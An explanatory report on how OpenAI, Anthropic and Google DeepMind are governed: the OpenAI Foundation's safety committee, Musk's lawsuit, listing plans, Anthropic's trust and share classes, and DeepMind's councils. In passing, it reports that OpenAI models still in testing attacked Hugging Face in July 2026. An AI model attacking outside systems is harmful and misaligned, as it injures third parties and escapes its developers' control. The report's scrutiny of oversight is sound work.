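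Finally, the attorneys general wanted some of the Foundation's directors to have no role in running the business. They gave OpenAI a year to ensure that at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, did not also sit on the company's board.

### How a model gets released

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each new model and recommends safeguards. In the hospital example, the group might conclude that the model is too good at finding weaknesses in networks, and advise OpenAI to offer it only to vetted security firms for the first few months.

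The group's advice goes to Altman, or someone he designates, who makes the company's decision. He may accept the advice, ask for something stricter, or decide that a filter on dangerous requests is enough and release the model to the public, and the group itself cannot stop him. According to Stokel-Walker, the chief executive decides at this stage whether a model is safe enough to release.

If Altman chose the wide release, the Safety and Security Committee could ask for more test results, insist on limiting it to the vetted firms or halt it altogether, without having to show that the model had crossed one of the framework's thresholds. But the committee has to know enough to intervene, and Kolter's right to information covers what the company shares with its own directors, so he might not learn of a danger that managers never report to the board.

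It is less clear what would happen if Altman and the committee disagreed and neither gave way. The memorandum refers to a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee an "effective approval right", but OpenAI has not published that contract or the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority. The Preparedness Framework does not answer the question either, because it dates from April 2025 and does not describe the new structure or the committee's power to require safeguards.

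The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's own testimony in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026), in an audit of the first year, quotes him as saying that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, that its requests for more data had caused delays on many other occasions, and that the company had never pushed back. Kolter has an obvious interest in describing his committee as effective, though he was under oath. He did not say which models were involved or what had worried the committee, so it is impossible to tell whether it prevented serious harm or held up a product by a few days.

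A model can also do damage before it is released. The committee oversees how OpenAI develops models, but the power that the attorneys general spelled out is the power to halt releases. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested. OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee its investigation of the attack. It is not publicly known whether the committee knew about the earlier warning signs.

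### The first year

For most of the first year, Kolter was the only Foundation director who was not also a director of the company. In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Not For Private Gain pointed out that both men run companies that are important OpenAI customers.

On September 9 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as its second independent director. He can observe meetings of the company's board but has no vote there. The appointment met the attorneys general's condition seven weeks before the deadline, and left nine of the Foundation's 11 directors on both boards. If the Foundation had to decide whether to remove the company's directors for neglecting safety, those nine would be voting on themselves and their fellow directors. The two independent directors could argue for removal but would not have enough votes to carry it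 on their own.

Overlapping boards are normal in business, where a parent company and its subsidiary usually have the same goals. At OpenAI, the parent exists partly to restrain the subsidiary. The attorneys general tried to address this by requiring directors who serve on both boards to take annual training on which duty applies when. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thought the settlement was stronger than the earlier proposals. But she said of directors who serve on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

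Two campaign groups that want tighter control of OpenAI published detailed assessments of the year. Their judgments are those of critics, but much of what they cite is on the public record.

Staff of Encode AI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology wrote Not For Private Gain's audit, which covers 20 commitments one by one. It appeared in September, before they knew of Christiano's appointment.

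| Not For Private Gain's verdict | Commitments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Foundation holds Class N shares; committee has delayed releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Committee's contractual approval right; meetings with the attorneys general |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Only the mission counts in safety decisions; resources for the Foundation; independent majority on the company's board |
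| Uncertain or not yet due | 3 | Second independent director; first annual report |

The audit found no clear breach. Its largest category is "presumed compliant", which mostly means that the campaigners saw no sign of a violation and had no way to check. They based their doubts about the mission-only rule largely on the Hugging Face attack, reasoning that a company which put safety first would have noticed and stopped its models sooner. The question is fair, but the attack is weak evidence that the rule was broken, because the rule governs directors' motives and a company can make bad safety mistakes without anyone having put money first.

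The complaint about resources is more persuasive. The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company, although it had hired people to give away money. The Foundation also had no chief executive. A few directors with other jobs would struggle to scrutinize a company that trains several frontier models a year unless they had staff who could interpret the test results.

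*OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site that graded the company in October 2026, was harsher. It judged that OpenAI had "Met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent", and called Christiano's appointment a last-minute step that looked like public relations. The appointment was made seven weeks early, so it was not really last-minute, but it did come soon after the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI was under heavy criticism.

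The site also alleges a pattern of self-dealing, relying on documents from Musk's lawsuit. Its main example is a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which it says Altman, Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held shares. It also says Altman's personal stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI are worth more than $2 billion. These holdings do not by themselves show that OpenAI paid too much or that anyone with a stake took part in the decision. But they matter for the requirement that most of the company's directors be independent, because the memorandum lets the company's own board decide who counts as independent.

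*OpenAI Report Card* accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission during the restructuring, whereas Not For Private Gain found the mission unchanged. The two groups appear to contradict each other, but they may be talking about different texts. The site refers to the wording of a mission statement, while the memorandum protects the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which is the text that the attorneys general can enforce.

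OpenAI's leaders have defended the arrangement in general terms. Taylor, the Foundation's chair, called it "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". But at the Musk trial he described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and said that the public benefit corporation was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain took this as a sign that he does not think of the Foundation as a supervisor. He may only have meant that the company employs the safety researchers. It does, and the attorneys general never tried to change that.

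Altman made the better case for the structure in September 2026. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying, "We have put up with this incredibly complicated structure for a long time". He said OpenAI had done so for moments like the present one, because it had to be able to make decisions that were not obviously good for its business or its shareholders. By then, OpenAI had slowed some of its training after the Hugging Face attack. Outsiders cannot tell whether the Foundation played any part in that decision, or whether managers would have done the same in an ordinary company.

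### Musk's lawsuit

While the attorneys general were negotiating, Musk was trying to undo the commercial structure in court. He had helped found OpenAI, left its board three years later and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, and later accused Microsoft of helping them.

Musk made two main claims. He alleged breach of charitable trust, arguing that his early dealings with Altman and Brockman had bound OpenAI to remain a nonprofit working for the public, and that they had broken this obligation by building a business. He also alleged unjust enrichment, arguing that they had profited personally from what belonged to the charity. Brockman testified that his stake was worth about $30 billion. Musk asked the court to award $150 billion in damages to charity rather than to himself, to remove Altman from the board, and to unwind the for-profit structure.

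OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, and that Musk had known this. According to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), OpenAI argued that he sued because he could not get sole control of the company and wanted to hold back a rival to xAI.

The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks and ended on May 18, 2026. The nine jurors deliberated for about two hours. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains that they stopped at the first question on the verdict form, whether Musk had sued in time. They found that he had missed the three-year deadline for his claims. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted it the same day and dismissed the case, including the claim against Microsoft.

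OpenAI won completely, but the court did not find that its conduct had been proper. It never decided whether the founders had created a charitable trust or, if they had, whether the 2019 and 2025 structures violated it. If the jury thought Musk had waited too long to sue, it had to find for OpenAI even if it believed his account.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, because the decision set "a precedent to loot charities" (*Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, Washington Examiner). He does not seem to have obtained a ruling by early December 2026, and reliable reports do not show whether he has filed. His prospects look poor because appeals courts are usually reluctant to overturn a jury's findings of fact. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the judge considered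 the timing of the suit a question of fact, with "a substantial amount of evidence" supporting the jury's answer. Even if Musk won, the appeals court would probably order another trial rather than rule on the trust.

If Musk's case is over, the attorneys general are best placed to raise the question again. They have agreed not to object to the restructuring, but California's agreement holds only if OpenAI told it everything material, and California reserved its other rights.

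The lawsuit did make OpenAI more transparent by making public the Microsoft contract, Kolter's account of the delayed models and Brockman's stake. Little of this would have come out through the quarterly meetings with California's attorney general, which are private.

### The plan to list OpenAI's shares

OpenAI now intends to sell shares to the public, and the verdict removed one obstacle to doing so. On June 8, 2026, the company said it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the US securities regulator. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced this because it expected the news to leak. AP (2026) notes that Anthropic had disclosed a similar step a week earlier.

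Anthropic listed in November, but OpenAI held back. In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, telling *Fortune* that "given everything happening with safety, right now would be an ill-advised moment". Safety may not have been the only reason, since the *New York Times* had reported in June, when markets were unsettled, that OpenAI was leaning towards 2027.

The company still expects to list in 2027. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) narrows this to the first half of the year and reports that OpenAI is trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had hoped to raise $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors were less interested than it expected. The article cites no source for this information, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

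Preparations for the listing are already affecting how OpenAI runs itself. In early December Brockman told staff in a memo that the company's most important measure would no longer be its number of users but "time-discounted revenue", which counts future income at its value today. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*, connects the change with reports that sales growth had stalled. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting, employees must now consider revenue before taking a project forward. Brockman also wrote that OpenAI should welcome the pressures that make a business disciplined and resist those that get in the way of its mission, but the memo does not seem to explain how employees should tell the two apart.

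A listing would bring in shareholders who had no part in the 2025 bargain. Because the threshold is lower for listed companies, anyone with $2 million worth of shares could sue over how the directors balance competing interests. Shareholders could use that right to defend the mission or to object that OpenAI was sacrificing too much profit, although the mission-only rule should give directors a good defence in disputes about safety. OpenAI would also have to describe its share classes and its directors' conflicts of interest in a prospectus, which would help outsiders.

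The Foundation's control does not end automatically when the company lists. Its powers last as long as it holds the Class N shares, and the memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give them up. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the shares and the committee's contractual rights will remain in place after the listing. If new investors demanded ordinary voting rights as a condition of investing, nine of the 11 people considering the request would also be directors of the company seeking the investment. The attorneys general would have 21 days' notice to decide whether to oppose the change.

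## Anthropic: a trust that elects directors and founders who hold the votes

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot Claude, listed its shares before OpenAI and has a different kind of check on its managers. People who had left OpenAI founded it in 2021. It has been a commercial company from the start, so no charity controls it and no attorney general negotiated over its structure. Like OpenAI's commercial arm, it is a public benefit corporation. Its stated public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good.

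The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a small body of people with no financial stake in Anthropic, elects most of the directors, while the company's seven founders control almost every other shareholder vote. Anthropic described this arrangement in its preliminary prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26. It marked the document as incomplete and open to change before the shares went on sale in November, so some details may have changed since.

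### Five classes of shares

The public can buy only one of Anthropic's five classes of shares, Class A.

| Class | Who holds it | What it decides | What it earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | Nothing |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven founders (one share) | Casts 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors | Nothing |
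| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on "certain limited matters" | Nothing |
| A | The public and the founders, among others | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | A share of the company's value |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | The same as Class A |

Founder control is common in the technology industry. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Founders usually get shares with extra votes, so they lose influence as they sell shares or give them away. Anthropic's founders won't lose influence this way, because their extra votes come from a single share and don't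 depend on how much of the company they own.

Each founder has about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at November's offer price. Together they own roughly 9% of the company, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. If they all do so, they will own about 2% of Anthropic but still cast more than half the votes. Issuing new shares does not dilute Class F's voting power either. Anthropic told investors that holders of Class A "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

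This arrangement emerged only in the months before the listing. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* (2026) carried a report in August that the founders would get extra votes. A month later, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the company was seeking to give them 50.1% of the votes.

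The founders vote Class F as a group, and a majority of them must agree on how. If they can't, its votes follow the split among Class A holders. Class F disappears once fewer than three of the seven have been members of Founder LLC for 90 days, while the trust's share has no end date.

Outside investors lost the right to elect a director of their own when Anthropic changed its structure. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes the seven-member board as it stood on October 7. The trust elected four directors. Common shareholders elected two, chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Holders of preferred shares, which investors typically buy in private companies, elected one, Yasmin Razavi. Under the October prospectus, the trust still elects the majority, but Class F holders decide who fills all the other seats.

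Anthropic's largest commercial partners hold Class N shares, which don't carry votes. Microsoft's votes gave it the power to block OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, but a Class N shareholder could not do the same at Anthropic. Class N shares generally convert to Class A when the partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so the restriction applies to the partner rather than the investment.

### The trustees

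The trust has five seats. According to Anthropic, trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so neither managers nor investors choose them. The trust agreement may contain further rules on selecting trustees, as loops points out.

As of October 2026, four of the trust's seats were filled. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank. Anthropic (2026) announced in July that Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, had joined them. Kahn (2026) reported in October that the newest trustee is Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on national security.

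The trust has had a good deal of turnover. Anthropic appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, as a trustee when Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism was leaving. Cuéllar is not on Lichtenberg's list of trustees in October.

In the prospectus, Anthropic lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise, but none of the four current members is best known for work on it. After a close reading of the prospectus in his newsletter, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That may be enough for picking capable directors. But if the trustees had to judge whether those directors were handling a dangerous model properly, they would need someone to interpret the test results, and the people best placed to do so are Anthropic employees.

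Outsiders know less about the trust's internal rules than about its rights as a shareholder. When loops wrote in early October, Anthropic had published neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement that the trust had apparently signed, and the trust did not have to file public documents. The voting agreement might oblige the trust to appoint certain directors. loops hoped that the listing would make both documents public. Two weeks later, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, still called the trust opaque. The prospectus has since made the trust's voting rights much clearer, but outsiders would also need to see the trust agreement to learn how trustees can lose their seats or who can rewrite the trust's rules.

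### If investors want a risky model released sooner

Suppose Anthropic's managers want to wait six months before releasing the model that testers think could help someone break into hospital networks, but investors want the revenue now. The investors propose a resolution to release it immediately, and every Class A holder except the founders votes for it. The resolution fails because the founders' Class F shares carry 50.1% of the votes, and their own Class A shares add some more. Even if it passed, it would probably count only as a request, since Delaware law puts a company's directors in charge of its business.

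Investors could win the vote if the founders were deadlocked. When all seven founders vote yes or no, one side has at least four votes, so a deadlock requires someone to abstain. A deadlock becomes more likely once a founder has left, because the remaining six could split three against three. If the founders were deadlocked and 70% of Class A votes favoured the release, Class F would split in the same proportion and the resolution would pass with 70%.

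Investors can also apply pressure by selling, which lowers the value of employees' shares. Now that Anthropic is listed, holders of about 24,000 shares ($2 million worth at the offer price) can sue over how the directors balance competing interests, though the lenient legal standard would make such a suit hard to win. The chip and cloud companies that hold Class N shares may have the most influence in practice because Anthropic depends on them for computing, but they would have to exert it through their contracts rather than their votes.

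The outcome is less clear if the managers agree with the investors and want to release the model at once. None of the five share classes carries a vote on releases. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, published in the newsletter Popular AI (2026), explains that executives and staff make product decisions under the board's supervision and that, according to the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees could advise against the release. They could also replace the directors they had elected with others who would stop it, but by then customers might already have the model.

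Bilanz reports that the trust can stop company decisions, which seems to conflict with this, but the two accounts may be compatible if the trust acts through its directors. Before the listing, Anthropic had to warn the trust in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and loops presumed this was meant to let the trust's directors prevent them. A warning about transfers would not necessarily cover an ordinary release, in which customers use the model but never receive a copy.

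The board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article from October, names its members as Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected both men to the board, though in Liddell's case this is an inference. The article does not mention any power to halt a release.

OpenAI's written rules are stricter on this point. Its Foundation could halt the hospital model, and the Foundation's directors would have to ignore the revenue, whereas Anthropic's directors may weigh that revenue against the danger to patients. But Anthropic's trustees are more detached from the business than the Foundation's directors, most of whom also sit on the board of the company they supervise.

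### If the trust wants to replace the chief executive

The trustees cannot dismiss Dario Amodei themselves, because hiring and firing the chief executive is the board's job. They would first ask the four directors they elect to do it, and could replace those directors if they refused. Four of the board's seven votes would be enough to dismiss him, and the founders could not block the replacements because their Class F stock carries no vote on the trust's seats. Under the filed terms, the trust should therefore be able to force his dismissal.

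The trust would have had more trouble in early October. One of its four seats had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May, so the six remaining directors could have split three against three. The chief executive could break ties at that time unless he had a conflict of interest, as he would have had in a vote on his own job, so the motion would presumably have failed. The trust could have prevented this by filling the seat, which loops was already urging it to do.

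If Amodei were dismissed, the founders could use Class F to keep him on the board. If he also remained a member of Founder LLC, he would still have a say in how the Class F votes are cast on other matters. His successor would have to run Anthropic with the remaining founders, some of whom might want Amodei back.

The trust would also have to consider Anthropic's employees. OpenAI employees' threat to leave helped bring Altman back in 2023, and Anthropic's could make the same threat. They may not need to, because Class E appears to give them a formal way to side with the founders.

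### If founders and employees want to change the trust's powers

Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders, "with the employees", can overrule the trust. If he is right, the founders and employees together would win this dispute, and the trust would keep its other powers only while at least one of the two groups supported them.

Neither the founders nor the employees seem able to change the trust's powers alone. The prospectus's cover page mentions only "certain limited matters" on which employees may vote. In September, Business Standard described the planned employee shares as tie-breakers on some corporate issues, and Popular AI says they carry votes on "specified protections". These descriptions would fit a rule that the founders need the employees' agreement to change the trust's powers. Under such a rule, the employees would have the deciding vote in a conflict between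 the founders and the trust.

This would be a clearer rule than the one it replaces. In the September version of Anthropic's charter, loops found nothing that allowed other shareholders to override the trust. Converting the trust's special stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent and large majorities of several share classes. So any means of dissolving the trust without its consent had to be in the unpublished trust agreement. Critics had long complained about this secrecy. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently "overrule, modify, or abrogate" the trust on terms that outsiders could not check.

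The trust's protection now depends on details missing from the cover page, such as how large a majority of employees must agree to strip it of its powers and how quickly they can vote. If half the staff could do so within a week, the trustees would be unwise to dismiss a popular chief executive. A successor would have time to win employees over if the vote required three quarters of them and took several months.

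Employees' votes are also hard to predict. Many own Class A shares or expect to, so a trust that kept delaying products would cost them money. But some joined Anthropic because they worry about AI, and they may know more than the trustees about what its models can do. The founders have a further advantage because they run the company that hires and promotes these employees.

### Arguments about the design

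In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, its original explanation of the arrangement, Anthropic argued that being a public benefit corporation gave its directors legal room to weigh the wider effects of releasing a model. But the company "didn't feel it was enough" for the problems it expected from much more powerful AI, because directors who are allowed to put safety first can still choose not to. Having a trust pick most of the directors is meant to make the board more likely to put safety first. When it announced Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic called the trust a check on how it develops and deploys AI and stressed that the trustees are independent of managers and investors and own no shares.

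Some of the lawyers who have praised the design worked on it. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman presented the trust as "an innovative answer" to the question of whether corporate governance can help keep AI safe. John Morley is a law professor at Yale, and the other two are partners at the law firm Wilson Sonsini. All three had, as they disclosed, served as Anthropic's outside counsel, so their praise counts for less. In *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, a discussion with the corporate law scholar Roberto Tallarita, Frazier (2026) called the structure in the prospectus an "experiment in corporate governance". That seems fair, since there is no publicly known case of the trust removing a director or forcing managers to change course.

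The law professor Jesse Fried (2026) is much more critical. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Put Prophets Before Profits*, a July opinion piece in the *Wall Street Journal*, he argues that "mission" directors control both companies. These directors may own little or no stock and do not answer to investors, and their missions allow or require them to sacrifice profit for the benefit of humanity. He sees this as a risk to investors, especially at OpenAI, and doubts that it will do humanity much good.

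Fried knows of only one other company that has had such directors, the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When its founders sold it to the consumer goods company Unilever in 2000, Unilever agreed to share control with independent directors whom it could not remove and who chose their own successors. They could defend the brand's "social mission" whatever it cost Unilever. Fried calls the result a "spectacular failure". In 2022 the two sides went to court over Unilever's sale of the ice-cream business in Israel.

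The comparison works best for the way Anthropic's trustees choose one another. People who select their own successors and bear no financial loss can drift far from what anyone else wants, and neither customers nor shareholders can vote them out. An override by founders and employees, if it works as Mowshowitz thinks, would partly remedy this. It would weaken the trust as a check on the founders, but it would also keep trustees with eccentric views from running the company indefinitely.

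Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Ben & Jerry's independent directors had power over only one subsidiary, and its parent company had different aims, so the two sides could fight for years without either winning. Anthropic has a single board, which can settle disputes by vote, and the trust elects a majority of its members. Anthropic's decisions could also harm more people outside the company than an ice cream maker's could. Releasing a dangerous model early could hurt people who never did business with Anthropic, and directors who thought only of shareholders would have less reason to protect them.

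Fried also wrote before Anthropic revealed the founders' 50.1%. He told investors that the chief executives did not control these companies. Dario Amodei still does not formally control Anthropic, since he is one of seven founders and his job depends on directors whom the trust elects. But Mowshowitz expects the founders to "largely run Anthropic indefinitely". That may reassure investors who worry about mission directors, but probably not anyone who hoped the trust would restrain the founders.

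Anthropic answers in its prospectus that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They may well be more committed to safety than the average shareholder, and their pledges to give away most of their wealth make this more believable. Still, this argument for Class F relies on the good intentions of the people at the top, and the company created the trust because those might not be enough. Class F protects the founders from investors, but it doesn't protect outsiders if the founders themselves make a serious mistake.

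Once the founders have gone and Class F has ended, Class A holders will elect the minority of directors, and the trust will have the most power in the company. The board will also split into three groups that serve three-year terms, a system that companies once widely used to fend off hostile takeovers. Reuters points out that most large US companies have moved away from this system in this century and now elect every director annually. Anthropic has also planned for the trust losing its share. If that share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the rules on the company's public benefit.

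### The share sale of November 2026

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, and they began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19. The price was above the expected range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reported that the sale initially raised a record $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion that the rocket company SpaceX had raised in June.

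The banks then took up their option to buy more shares. Anthropic (2026) gave the public offering's final total as $93.5 billion, of which it received $91.6 billion before fees and existing shareholders received the rest. It raised another $26.0 billion by selling Class N shares to seven companies: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and a subsidiary of the chipmaker TSMC. The shares sold in the public offering made up only about 6% of the company.

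The shares closed their first day at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, while US stock indexes fell to seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Buyers knew that their votes would not decide anything, but they do not seem to have demanded much of a discount. This is not very surprising given research, cited by Lichtenberg, on technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Those with several share classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with one class trailed slightly. The research doesn't show that founder control improves performance, because the founders of very promising companies are in the best position to insist on it. It also offers little evidence about trusts like Anthropic's, which hardly any company has had.

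Anthropic's business was growing quickly before the sale. Mowshowitz, relying partly on Bloomberg, reports revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter, up 45% from the second, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. He calculates that it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. It still reported a loss of about $80 billion, which he attributes to the accounting for notes that convert into shares. Anthropic had raised money through these notes, and the amount it owed on paper rose as the shares became more valuable.

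Anthropic's commitments are much larger than its profits. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) cites $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure from the prospectus, and Mowshowitz puts all of the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the listing and would have nearly $250 billion, before fees, with the money from both November sales. It therefore has to earn most of what it has promised to spend, or raise it later. At the third quarter's rate, $800 billion is about 12 years of revenue.

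Because of the commitments, the market can still put pressure on a company whose shareholders cannot outvote its founders. If growth slows, the share price will probably fall, new capital will become more expensive and employees' savings will shrink. The founders can ignore a hostile shareholder resolution, but they still have to pay for computing. Kahn also expected the listing to put increasing pressure on Anthropic's governance.

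The listing does give outsiders more information. Anthropic must now publish quarterly results and audited annual accounts, and promptly disclose certain major events. Shareholders can sue if it misleads them about something important, including its risks. But these rules are meant to protect investors, so they don't generally require a company to publish its safety tests or explain how it uses unreleased models in its own work.

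They may also affect how the company talks about danger. The prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a warning few companies give investors. Mowshowitz still thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, to sound as much like a normal company as possible. Lawyers write much of a prospectus to protect the company from lawsuits, so it is a poor guide to what managers privately believe. It is more useful as a record of what investors knew when they bought.

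The trust is supposed to make the board more independent of managers. But its control of the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from some of the usual requirements, including an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee, where she helps choose candidates for the board.

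Mowshowitz read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would not slow frontier model development on its own, because the whole industry would have to do so together. Eleven days after trading began, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model. So far, the listing has not stopped its managers from making a decision that shareholders might dislike.

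## Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek: AGI research with no foundation or trust in charge

The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust can replace directors without management's approval. Other companies that pursue AGI have no such body. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, which earns most of its money from advertising. Elon Musk controls xAI, and the hedge fund founder Liang Wenfeng controls DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Comparing them with OpenAI and Anthropic gives some idea of whether an unusual structure changes what a company does.

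### How DeepMind became part of Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. They wanted to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, at a time when few researchers would admit to working on AGI. Google bought the company in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. Hassabis said in a 2015 interview that Google had accepted the conditions that it would not use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence work and that it would set up an ethics board.

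Google never said who sat on that board. In 2019 *1843*, *The Economist*'s sister magazine, reported that an unpublished contract would give the board control of AGI if DeepMind built it. OpenAI once similarly reserved AGI for its nonprofit, but it did so publicly, and attorneys general supervised the nonprofit. A secret contract between a company and its owner protects the public much less, because they can change or ignore it without the public knowing.

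According to a 2021 report in the *Wall Street Journal*, DeepMind's founders also spent years asking Google for legal independence through the kind of structure nonprofits use, arguing that no single company should control such powerful AI. Google refused, and DeepMind told its staff in April 2021 that the talks were over. The founders had little to bargain with. They had already sold the company, which lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent waived a £1.1 billion debt that year. They could have resigned and hoped their researchers would follow, but they would have needed another backer willing to fund years of unprofitable work.

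DeepMind did try open oversight in one field, health. In 2016 it appointed outside reviewers, who published their findings, but the panel ended because Google decided in 2018 to absorb DeepMind's health business. The UK's data protection regulator did not need Google's consent to act, and in 2017 it found that a London hospital trust had broken the law by giving DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients.

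In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and put Hassabis in charge. The combined laboratory pooled the two groups' researchers and computing and became responsible for Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. This made the people who had once asked for distance from Google's business central to it.

### Who can stop a release at Google DeepMind

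Hassabis was chief executive as of September 2026. Google DeepMind has described two internal safety advisory groups, the Responsibility and Safety Council and the AGI Safety Council, which Legg leads. Under the 2025 version of its safety framework, these councils or a compliance council at Google would review the company's plan for any model that reached a warning threshold for dangerous abilities.

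It is hard to tell how much power these councils have. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on large-scale risks, grades AI companies twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) credited Google DeepMind with extending its framework to manipulation, misaligned models and internal deployment, but found no formal audit and said it was unclear which internal body could halt a deployment against executives' wishes.

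Suppose Google DeepMind had built the model that might help someone break into hospital networks. The councils could advise offering it only to vetted security firms. If Google DeepMind's managers and Alphabet's chief executive preferred a wide release, only Alphabet's board would clearly have the authority to stop them. The directors may consider the danger to patients, but Alphabet is an ordinary corporation whose charter includes no public benefit purpose.

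| Check on Google DeepMind | Inside or outside Alphabet | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety councils | Inside | Review models and recommend safeguards | No published power to overrule executives |
| Alphabet's chief executive and board | Inside | Overrule Google DeepMind and set its budget | Work for Alphabet and its shareholders |
| Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders | Inside, as shareholders | Elect the board, with just over half the votes in 2025 | No duty to put safety first |
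| Data protection and competition authorities | Outside | Investigate, fine and order changes | Cover privacy and market power, not most dangers of AGI |
| Courts | Outside | Compensate people whom the company has wronged | Usually act after the harm |
| European and Californian AI laws | Outside | Impose duties on developers of the largest models | Leave much of the testing to the developer |

Google's employees have also tried to influence how it uses AI. In a case the Future of Life Institute cites as evidence, an AI engineer claimed before a UK employment tribunal that Google unfairly dismissed him for protesting against its military work for Israel. Google disputes his account.

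In July 2026 Hassabis proposed another outside check, a US-led standards body that would test advanced models. It would be similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that oversees US stockbrokers. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were discussing such a body. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, they now plan to go ahead without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027. The stockbrokers' regulator, by contrast, has government backing, and brokers cannot simply ignore it. A body that Google helps to run and can leave would be a weaker check, though outsiders might still learn something useful from its tests.

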